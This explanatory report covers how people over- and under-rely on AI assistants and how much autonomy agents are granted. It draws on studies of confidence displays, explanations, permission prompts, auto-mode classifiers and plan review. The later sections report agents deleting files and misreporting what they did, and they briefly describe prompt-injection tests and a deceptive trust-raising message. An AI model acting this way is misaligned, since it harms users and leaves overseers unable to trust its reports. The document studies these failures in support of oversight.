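Algorithm aversion also depends on the circumstances. Pyae cites older experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed humans, and others in which they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. The programmers who refused to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, showed no aversion to it.

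In METR's first experiment, programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They may have relied on the AI too little, or they may have been right to reject the rest. We can't tell which from the acceptance rate, because it doesn't measure how much of the rejected code was good.

There is less evidence on excessive checking and under-reliance than on over-reliance. Yazan and colleagues describe under-reliance as understudied, and *Alignment Debt* (2025) makes a similar point about the cumulative burden of routine checks, noting that most research has looked at high-stakes fields such as medicine and law. Many people surveyed find checking burdensome, but a burdensome check may still be worth making. To show that people check too much, researchers would have to record, for the same work, how often the assistant is wrong, how serious its errors are, how many of them the checks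 catch and how long the checks take. None of the studies of checking described here recorded all four.

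## Which interface features help people catch errors?

An interface can help the finance officer by making claims easier to check or by pointing out which ones need checking. Developers have tried showing the assistant's confidence, explaining its answers, linking to sources and making people stop and think. Liao's *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI* defines appropriate reliance as adopting good outputs and only good outputs, so these features work if people accept fewer wrong answers without also accepting fewer right ones.

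Suppose the officer who accepted 76 of 80 right recommendations and 14 of 20 wrong ones could use either of two new features, each of which cuts the number of wrong ones accepted to 10. With the first, the officer still accepts 76 right ones, but with the second, a warning on every claim, the officer accepts only 60. Both lower the over-reliance rate from 70% to 50%, but the second also raises the under-reliance rate from 5% to 25%. The second feature makes the officer more cautious but no better at telling which recommendations are wrong.

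The extra caution can still be worth its cost. The warning makes the officer redo 20 more claims at $20 each, which costs $400, and prevents four errors at $200 each, which saves $800. If an error cost only $50, the warning would cost more than it saved.

### Confidence displays

A label such as "high confidence" beside an answer can help people see which answers to check, provided the assistant is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when that condition holds and when it fails.

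In one study, 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For each puzzle, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. On eight puzzles, its confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. On seven, this was reversed, and on the other five its confidence was medium.

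When the confidence was a correct guide, the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. When it was misleading, the gain was 2 points, which could be chance. Each figure in the table divides how often people made the harmful choice by how often they made the helpful one, so a figure above 1 means the harmful choice was more common.

| AI's stated confidence | AI wrong, person right at first: giving up the right answer rather than keeping it | AI right, person wrong at first: keeping the wrong answer rather than switching |
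|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

When the assistant showed low confidence rather than high, people followed less wrong advice but also ignored more right advice. A confidence display therefore helps people tell right advice from wrong only if the assistant is usually more confident when it is right.

Fregosi and colleagues call the two kinds of puzzle "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but the difference between them is closer to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Better calibration alone therefore won't make a confidence display help people catch errors. The agents in the Princeton reliability study had weak discrimination, so a display of their confidence would often show higher confidence for a wrong answer than for a right one.

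The experiment has two other weaknesses. Everybody saw a confidence label with every answer, so we can't tell how they would have done with the answers alone. Each puzzle also came with the same advice and label for everyone, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles. That could explain why medium confidence protected people from wrong advice better than low confidence did.

Participants rated the advice as more useful when the AI's confidence was high (2.48 out of 4) than when it was low (1.87). Ratings differed much less between confidence that matched whether the advice was correct (2.21) and confidence that didn't (2.09). A developer who relied on these ratings would have more reason to make an assistant sound confident than to make its confidence informative.

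Some interfaces highlight the words in an answer where the model's confidence was lowest. A 2024 review for Microsoft by Passi and colleagues describes two experiments with different results. When people used a language model to research cars, this highlighting more than doubled their accuracy, especially where the model had made a mistake. It did not help programmers using a model to complete code, who did better when the software highlighted the code they were likely to need to edit. A model's confidence may be low because several variable names would work equally well, and a programmer gains nothing from checking that choice.

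### Why explanations persuade

People often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the assistant is competent and don't examine what it says. They can then miss the bad reasons that should come with a wrong answer and help them catch it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations and sources in the same experiment. They asked 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, and half of the answers were right. Answers had a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not do their own searches, and they never learned whether they had been right.

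The first two columns of figures show how often people agreed with Theta. We can use these rates to calculate how often people would be right overall with an assistant that is right 50% or 90% of the time, assuming they accept its answers at the same rates.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People right if the assistant is right 50% of the time | People right if the assistant is right 90% of the time |
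|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

(People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations alone don't help people catch errors, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones. People rated how well Theta justified its answers at 5.52 out of 7 when the explained answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so it seems they couldn't tell which explanations were bad. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. When a right answer came without an explanation, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, but only 28% did when it came with one.

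Even so, explanations made people more accurate on average, because they raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. This benefit grows with the assistant's accuracy. If the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time, people do better with both explanations and sources than with sources alone, even though they accept more of its wrong answers. A developer who looked only at over-reliance would choose sources alone, which is the worse design for an assistant above that threshold.

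### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Whether an explanation helps people catch errors depends largely on how much work it saves them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

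In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also drew its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the line.

The drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits in small and medium mazes, but it reduced these errors in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Following a line through a maze that size is much easier than solving it. When the researchers described the same path in words ("left, up, right..."), which were much harder to use, people accepted about as many wrong exits as they did with no explanation.

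The researchers also raised the reward for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, and people accepted fewer wrong exits. This supports the claim that people choose how much to check, though it doesn't show they choose well.

The study reports over-reliance but not how often people rejected correct exits. However, overall accuracy in the largest mazes also rose, so any right answers people lost must have been fewer than the errors they caught.

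In the most extreme version, everything after the point where the AI's path crossed a wall turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. Few assistants could do the same, because the software has to locate the mistake, and software that can do that could usually correct the answer or withhold it. Drawing the path is more realistic, since it exposes the mistake without the software having to detect it.

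Many tasks have no equivalent of a path through a maze. To check a summary of a long contract, someone has to read the contract, and an explanation of the summary only adds to the reading. Expense claims are easier to check. The assistant could show the amount claimed, the matching line of the receipt and the exchange rate side by side. Suppose this cuts the officer's check from six minutes to two and the officer still catches 80% of errors. At a 2% error rate, the check still saves $3.20 but now costs $2 instead of $6, so it is worth doing.

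Other kinds of explanation give people evidence against the answer. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw background information from outside the model's training data agreed with 47% of wrong answers, compared with 61% among people who didn't see it. In another experiment, people checked facts using arguments for and against each claim. This improved their accuracy by about 20% in cases where a one-sided explanation would have been wrong. Both aids can also mislead people. Background information made people more confident in their own judgement even when they were wrong.

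### Sources that most people never open

Sources did better than explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Adding sources cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%, while acceptance of right answers rose from 67% to 73%. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was, which suggests that sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

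Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one got 37% of the questions right, against 24% for those who opened none. Those who opened sources also took about twice as long. Participants chose whether to look, so some of the difference may be because more careful people opened sources. Even 37% is low, given that the links were one click away and generally accurate.

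The result may not apply widely, mainly because the experiment used good sources. Kim and colleagues found that all the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They warn that broken or irrelevant links might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it. If most people never open the links, bad ones will persuade them nearly as well as good ones. Placing the relevant passage beside the answer would let people check it without opening a link, though this experiment didn't test that.

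Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Such contradictions helped people catch errors, but people still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

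Kim and colleagues suggest having software highlight contradictions. That could work well, because a program can detect that two statements conflict without determining which is true. But none of Theta's right answers contained a contradiction, so we don't know whether highlighting would also make people distrust answers that are right but badly explained. Three questions are also too few to rule out that those wrong answers were easier to doubt for other reasons.

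Asking the assistant more questions seems a poor substitute for checking its answers. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

### Making people stop and think

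If people don't examine explanations, an interface can try to make them do so with what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Hospitals were already using these, for example as checklists or pauses before a diagnosis, when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was lower but tasted similar. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think:

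- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to decide first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most, so those most likely to accept an answer without thought may gain the least.

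Forced reflection has a more serious problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that designs that force people to reflect made them rely less on the AI's correct suggestions as well as its wrong ones. The designs seem to have made people more cautious in general, as a warning on every expense claim would.

A delay is worthwhile only if it saves more money by preventing errors than it costs in the officer's time. If that time is worth $1 a minute, a 30-second wait on each of 100 claims costs $50. At a 2% error rate, the errors in those claims cost $400, so the wait has to prevent at least one error in eight to break even, and more if it also leads the officer to reject correct claims. A ten-second wait has to prevent only about one in 24.

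Participants in the puzzle experiment also had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, so people who see an answer immediately may rely on it more than those results suggest.

Later work has tried to make people think without simply delaying them. Passi and colleagues describe one experiment in which questions about an AI's claim helped people notice faulty logic, and another in which a model's criticism of its own summaries helped people find 50% more mistakes. But questions take effort to answer, and people who see more of an assistant's mistakes may think less of its work, including the parts that are good.

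### Adapting to the user's trust

Features that are always on give suspicious and trusting users the same help. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead tried varying the help according to how much people trusted the assistant at the time.

The participants were people with degrees, who answered school science questions, and doctors, who made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Afterward they learned who had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

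The ratings predicted what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times.

The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They counted only problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and added the over-reliance and under-reliance rates to get total inappropriate reliance.

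| When the AI intervened | What it showed | Reduction in inappropriate reliance | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust below 5 | Reasons for its answer | 9% to 38% | 10% to 19% |
| Trust above 8 | Reasons against its answer | 19% to 36% | 8% to 20% |

The ranges cover three settings: science questions with a well-calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident AI, and diagnoses. The best figures, 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy, therefore come from different interventions, and each applies only to cases where the person disagreed with the AI and had very low or very high trust in it. The gains across all disagreements were smaller.

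Of these features, this one comes closest to passing the test by design, because it counters whichever mistake the user is more likely to make. Timing seems to matter too. Doctors made worse decisions when the AI always explained its answers than when it never did. A ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced inappropriate reliance, which suggests that Buçinca's method works better when used selectively.

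A smaller experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is weak by current standards. The software asked it each question ten times, took the most common answer and used the share of runs that gave that answer as the model's confidence. If any run had reached the other answer, the software showed that run's reasoning as an argument against the most common one. At moments of low or high trust, people's accuracy rose from 58% to 68%. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%.

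Each condition had only 20 or 30 people. The help people received could also change their later trust, so moments of low trust may not be comparable across groups. Both problems make the exact effect sizes uncertain.

The biggest practical problem is measuring how much the user trusts the assistant. In the experiments, people rated their trust after every problem, which few would accept at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from behaviour and results, such as how often the AI had been right recently. Estimates from their best method had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. No method was good at detecting low or high trust. All scored 0.5 or less on a scale where 1 means finding every such moment without false alarms.

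High trust also isn't always a mistake. A trust rating of 9 or 10 was probably too high for the well-calibrated AI, which was right 71% of the time. But if an assistant is right 99% of the time, giving its most trusting users reasons to doubt it could make them reject good answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare users' trust with the assistant's reliability, which requires developers to know how reliable it is at the task.

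#### When does managing trust become manipulation?

An assistant that tailors what it shows to a user's state of mind is designed to change what that user does. A company that earns money from use could keep the feature that reassures doubtful users but drop the warnings for trusting ones. Users would have trouble noticing, since each would see only their own version.

Srinivasan and Thomason reject using such systems to mislead people. They recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust, and say that it should not misrepresent what the AI believes. One of their own experimental conditions is hard to reconcile with that principle. When trust was low, participants saw a message that the AI was thinking for ten seconds, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message was meant to make people take the advice more seriously. It didn't, but a version that worked would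 raise trust through a false statement.

Giving people true and relevant reasons is easier to defend, because they can examine the reasons and still decide for themselves. But a selection of true reasons can still mislead. A developer can reduce this risk by letting every user open the arguments on both sides at any time, and using the user's level of trust only to decide which arguments appear first. The developer should also publish how the system affects acceptance of right answers and wrong answers separately. If acceptance of both rises, the system is promoting the assistant even when it is wrong.

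### Safeguards that backfire

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI* turns this kind of research into advice for the company's product teams. Its three goals are to give users a realistic idea of what the system can do, to signal when they should check, and to make checking easy. It warns that even incorrect explanations can raise trust, and that people can trust an answer more simply because it includes sources. It also says that the risk is greater when an AI can act before anyone reviews the action. Permission prompts are meant to give users that chance to review.

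In *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, a talk about Microsoft's internal research, Vorvoreanu reports that even advanced users tend to think of generative AI as a kind of web search, and that most people are not inclined to check what it produces. One of the talk's examples is the notice in many products that AI-generated content may be incorrect. People seem to have learned this, but the notice doesn't include a warning that content may also be incomplete. A user can check every sentence of a summary and still miss that it leaves out the most important point.

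Vorvoreanu also argues that numbered references make an answer look like a research paper, which suggests a rigour it may not have. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, however, sources on average made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Both could be right, because the experiment used good sources and told participants they could open them. In a product with poor sources and hurried users, references may only make answers look rigorous.

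Passi and colleagues warn that adding every safeguard at once can backfire by giving users too much to read and do. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) advise teams to test each measure with users.

Satisfaction ratings can mislead a team running those tests. People gave the worst ratings to the forced-reflection designs that worked best, and they found confident advice more useful whether or not the confidence was justified. A team that relies only on ratings could remove its best safeguard. It also needs to give users a mixture of outputs it knows to be right and wrong, and count how many of each they accept. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of wrong outputs accepted, it would need about 80 decisions on wrong outputs for each version of the interface, and more if many of those decisions come from the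 same few people.

### A new feature with no track record

When the expense assistant first offers to pay claims, nobody has tested its payments or its confidence in them. It may report 95% confidence in each payment, but until somebody has compared such figures with results, showing them could mislead the officer as badly as the wrong labels did in the puzzle experiment. Reusing the confidence figures from sorting claims would be no better, because they describe a different task.

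A developer might label every payment "medium confidence" as an honest compromise, but the main problem is that the officer can't use an identical label to decide which payments to check. In the puzzle experiment, medium-confidence advice rarely led people to give up a right answer, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer more often than they switched. A plain count, such as "12 payments made, 12 checked, 0 errors found", would at least show how little evidence there is, though none of these experiments tested one.

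The assistant also can't adapt to the officer's trust until it has a success rate for payments, which it needs to determine whether that trust is too high.

The safest features to start with make errors visible without needing an estimate of how reliable the assistant is. Before a payment, the interface can show the officer the amount, the receipt and the employee's bank details together. Ordinary software can compare the account number with company records, look for duplicate payments and highlight any mismatch. These checks work equally well whether the assistant is right 60% or 99% of the time. They won't catch every error, so the officer shouldn't assume that a payment without a highlight is correct.

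Forced reflection also makes more sense for a new feature than for an old one. The officer could work out the first payments before seeing the assistant's figures. This is slow, but it makes the officer less likely to be swayed by the assistant, and it produces the record needed for a confidence display. By the rule of three, 60 payments without an error would mean that the failure rate is probably below 5%, and the officer could then decide whether further checks are worth the effort. If the assistant gets some payments wrong, the developer can check whether it was less confident about those, and display its confidence only if it was.

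## How much should an agent be allowed to do without asking?

When the expense assistant recommends paying a claim, a mistake does no harm until the finance officer accepts it, but when the assistant pays the claim itself, the money may be gone before anyone looks. To prevent harm from an agent's actions, the officer must therefore check them beforehand or make sure somebody can undo them.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger. Other damage is hard to see in the finished work. A coding agent can write a program that runs perfectly but delete an unrelated folder along the way, and even a careful review of the program won't reveal the loss. After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents work fast and across several systems, so small mistakes can spread before anyone steps in.

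The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before it happens. The officer could require a prompt before every payment, only before large ones, or never.

### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from late 2025 and early 2026 to study how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

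Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions behind them. Anthropic concludes that people keep supervising as they gain experience, but move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The interruption rate also doesn't show that they stop dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

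Anthropic also claims that models can handle more autonomy than users grant them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain it and that users were catching up with what existing models could already do. Among the company's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

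A capability test like METR's can't establish that an agent is safe to leave alone. The five hours METR reports are how long the tasks take humans, as Anthropic acknowledges, and failures in the test have no real-world consequences. A model that fails by producing nothing gets the same score as one that fails by wiping a database, but only the first is safe to leave alone.

Anthropic's usage records have a different weakness, because they show how agents perform while people watch and correct them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of sessions and users correct it in 20%. If every correction turned a failure into a success, the agent would succeed only 70% of the time on its own. To find out how much autonomy it can handle, developers would need to let it finish realistic tasks without help, in an environment where it can't do lasting damage, and record how bad its failures are.

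The same study looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the actions and judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. Claude also judged that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions on a long task would take about four irreversible ones.

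### Why permission prompts wear out

A permission prompt protects users only if they read it and understand from it what the action will do, and they often do neither.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes for whole tasks, though some of them may just want a different approach.

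An experiment that Anthropic reports in the same article provides better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These testers were approving something they should have refused, whereas the code reviewers who approved more of agents' work as they gained experience may have had good reasons.

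The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless people are at work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish it, since it was about to replace most of the prompts with an automatic check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5% within a session, because the stakes didn't change.

Users who do read a prompt may still not learn what they need to know. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorizes whatever code is in that file. In 80 reports, including a few of the same ones, the user had approved everything in advance, often to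 escape hundreds of prompts per session. ("YOLO mode" is a popular name for this setting.)

Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent damage, and only 31% were easy to repair. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account of events in 11%. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these figures don't show how often agents damage files, but they do show that users can't count on an agent to tell them when it has.

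A company can't assume that developers who review code carefully are also careful with approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers can return to code and see exactly what changed, but when they answer a prompt they have to predict an action's effects in the middle of other work.

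Warning developers about the dangers may not help much. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the risks probably doesn't make people careless, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be sensible.

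### Replacing the user with an automatic check

Anthropic responded by letting software approve most actions. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on most plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. A separate AI classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

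Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, a large improvement on 13.6%, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. But the catch rate doesn't measure how many safe commands auto mode blocked, and a system that blocked everything would catch 100%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

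In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 such attacks, each tried ten times, and none succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looks like an ordinary part of the job.

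The 720 failed attempts are weaker evidence than 720 independent trials would be, because they consist of ten tries at each of 72 attacks. If we count each attack once, the rule of three puts the success rate of similar attacks below about 4%. Attackers can also keep looking for one that works.

Fixing an agent's boundaries in advance also reduces permission prompts. Anthropic found that a sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files and network connections, cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes often block legitimate work, which pushes users to switch them off. They also found that sandboxes don't protect the files inside them. Similarly, an expense assistant confined to the payments system could still pay the wrong person.

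### Approving a plan instead of each step

People examine plans more critically than single actions, so a developer could move the main approval from each action to the plan. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents and tests a system that does this for coding agents.

Initial interviews with ten software practitioners showed that plan review can also become a formality. Six skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said they had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

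Waypoint tries to direct a reviewer's limited attention to what matters. The agent first studies the code without changing it, then writes a plan that sets out:

- what it examined and what it couldn't reach
- its assumptions, and whether it found evidence for each one
- its main decisions and the alternatives it rejected
- the tests that will show whether each stage is finished, with those that need human judgement marked

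Technical details stay hidden until the reviewer opens them. The reviewer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a test, then send the plan back for revision. The agent starts coding only when the reviewer accepts the plan.

Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without supervision.

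| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Developers' requests followed in the finished code | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time for the agent to write the code | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
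| Average cost of writing the code | $3.29 | $4.15 |

With Waypoint, developers spent more of their effort on what the software should do and how to test it. The agents also carried out more of the commitments in the plan, although six of the seven they missed in the ordinary mode concerned testing, final checks or working in small steps.

It's unclear whether the extra ten minutes of review produced better software. All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, but so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. The tests weren't very demanding, since one program passed despite lacking the planned web and mobile screens. On tasks this size, the experiment can't show that plan review prevents serious failures.

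Developers trusted Waypoint more and were more willing to let the agent carry out its plan unsupervised (3.88 out of 5, against 3.38), but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Felder and colleagues reply that people don't need to understand all the code, only the scope, assumptions and evidence of what they approve. That is reasonable, but most of the quiz was about the code, so a well-organized plan may still have raised people's confidence more than their understanding.

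Approving a plan also can't replace controls on risky actions. An agent may depart from the plan, and a harmless-looking step can have effects nobody foresaw. An officer could sensibly approve a plan to pay all of Friday's domestic claims under $50, provided the payment system rejects any other payment.

### A rule for widening autonomy

How much evidence the officer needs before removing a prompt depends mainly on how much a mistake would cost. If L is the expected loss the company will accept per action, and C is the cost of a failure, then the highest acceptable failure rate is:

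q = L ÷ C

By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is probably below q takes about 3 ÷ q, or 3 × C ÷ L, trials without a failure.

Suppose the company accepts an expected loss of $0.10 per payment. If an error costs $5 to reverse, the assistant can fail at most 2% of the time, and about 150 error-free payments would be enough evidence that it meets that limit. If an error permanently loses $1,000, the limit is 0.01%, and the officer would need about 30,000 error-free payments. At five claims a day, 150 payments take six weeks and 30,000 take about 24 years.

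Waiting for the evidence therefore won't work for the expensive errors. The officer can instead keep requiring confirmation, cap the amount or make the payment reversible. The table shows how much each would help.

| Arrangement | Average loss per error | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible $1,000 error, no safeguard | $1,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
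| Officer confirms and catches 13.6% of errors | $864 | 0.012% | about 26,000 |
| Officer confirms and catches 80% of errors | $200 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| Payment can be cancelled for $5, and someone notices 90% of errors in time | $104.50 | 0.1% | about 3,100 |
| Payments capped at $50 | $50 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Every error can be reversed for $5 | $5 | 2% | 150 |

A confirmation is worth almost nothing if the officer clicks through it as the testers did. A careful check helps much more but takes time. If it costs $6, like the officer's usual six-minute check, it is worthwhile only when the assistant fails more than 0.75% of the time. When the failure rate is between 0.01% and 0.75%, the assistant isn't dependable enough to make unlimited payments alone, but fully checking every payment costs more than it saves. A cap on each payment or a cancellation period is better in that range. The cap should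 also limit the daily total, because 100 duplicate payments of $50 would still lose $5,000.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that makes an agent's mistakes with files reversible. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them and keeps a snapshot after each command. It interrupts the user when the agent tries to open something sensitive, because reading a secret cannot be undone. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions. Bank transfers and emails need a different kind of delay, such as holding payments until the end of the day.

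The rule assumes that past cases resemble future ones, so the count may have to start again after an update. It offers little protection against an attacker who writes instructions to the assistant into a receipt, because 30,000 honest receipts don't show how the assistant would handle that one. The $0.10 limit applies to each action, so an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month could lose $1,000 a month without exceeding it. A company that couldn't survive one very large loss needs a firm cap, however small the expected loss.

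### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is the developer's choice, separate from what the agent is able to do, so it need not increase as agents become more capable. Their essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the expense assistant might work |
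|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The officer processes claims and asks for help with particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the claims, and the officer can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant does the work but asks for the officer's advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant asks only when it is stuck or has to make certain payments |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant pays every claim, and the officer can only read the log or switch it off |

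An assistant could work at any of these levels with the same model and tools. The essay proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover only one set of tools and one setting, so a developer who added a payment tool would have to renew it. This would keep an assistant from using the autonomy it had earned sorting claims to start paying them.

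A single autonomy level for a whole agent is too coarse, though. The officer may want to be an observer for taxi fares and an approver for flights. In *Position*, a paper on the human side of coding agents, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers shouldn't treat autonomy as one global setting, because users need more control at some points of a task than at others. People may not make these distinctions unprompted. In the survey of 203 developers, differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2.1%. Much of the rest was unexplained, but this suggests that personal habit matters more than the type of work.

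Other researchers argue that agents with more autonomy must be more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues want stricter requirements for agents that act without approval, and Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents at all, because risk grows with autonomy. The rule gives a rough idea of how much the requirement should rise. If the officer's confirmation catches 80% of errors, an assistant that acts without it must fail one-fifth as often to keep losses the same. If the confirmation catches 13.6%, the failure rate has to fall by only 13.6%.

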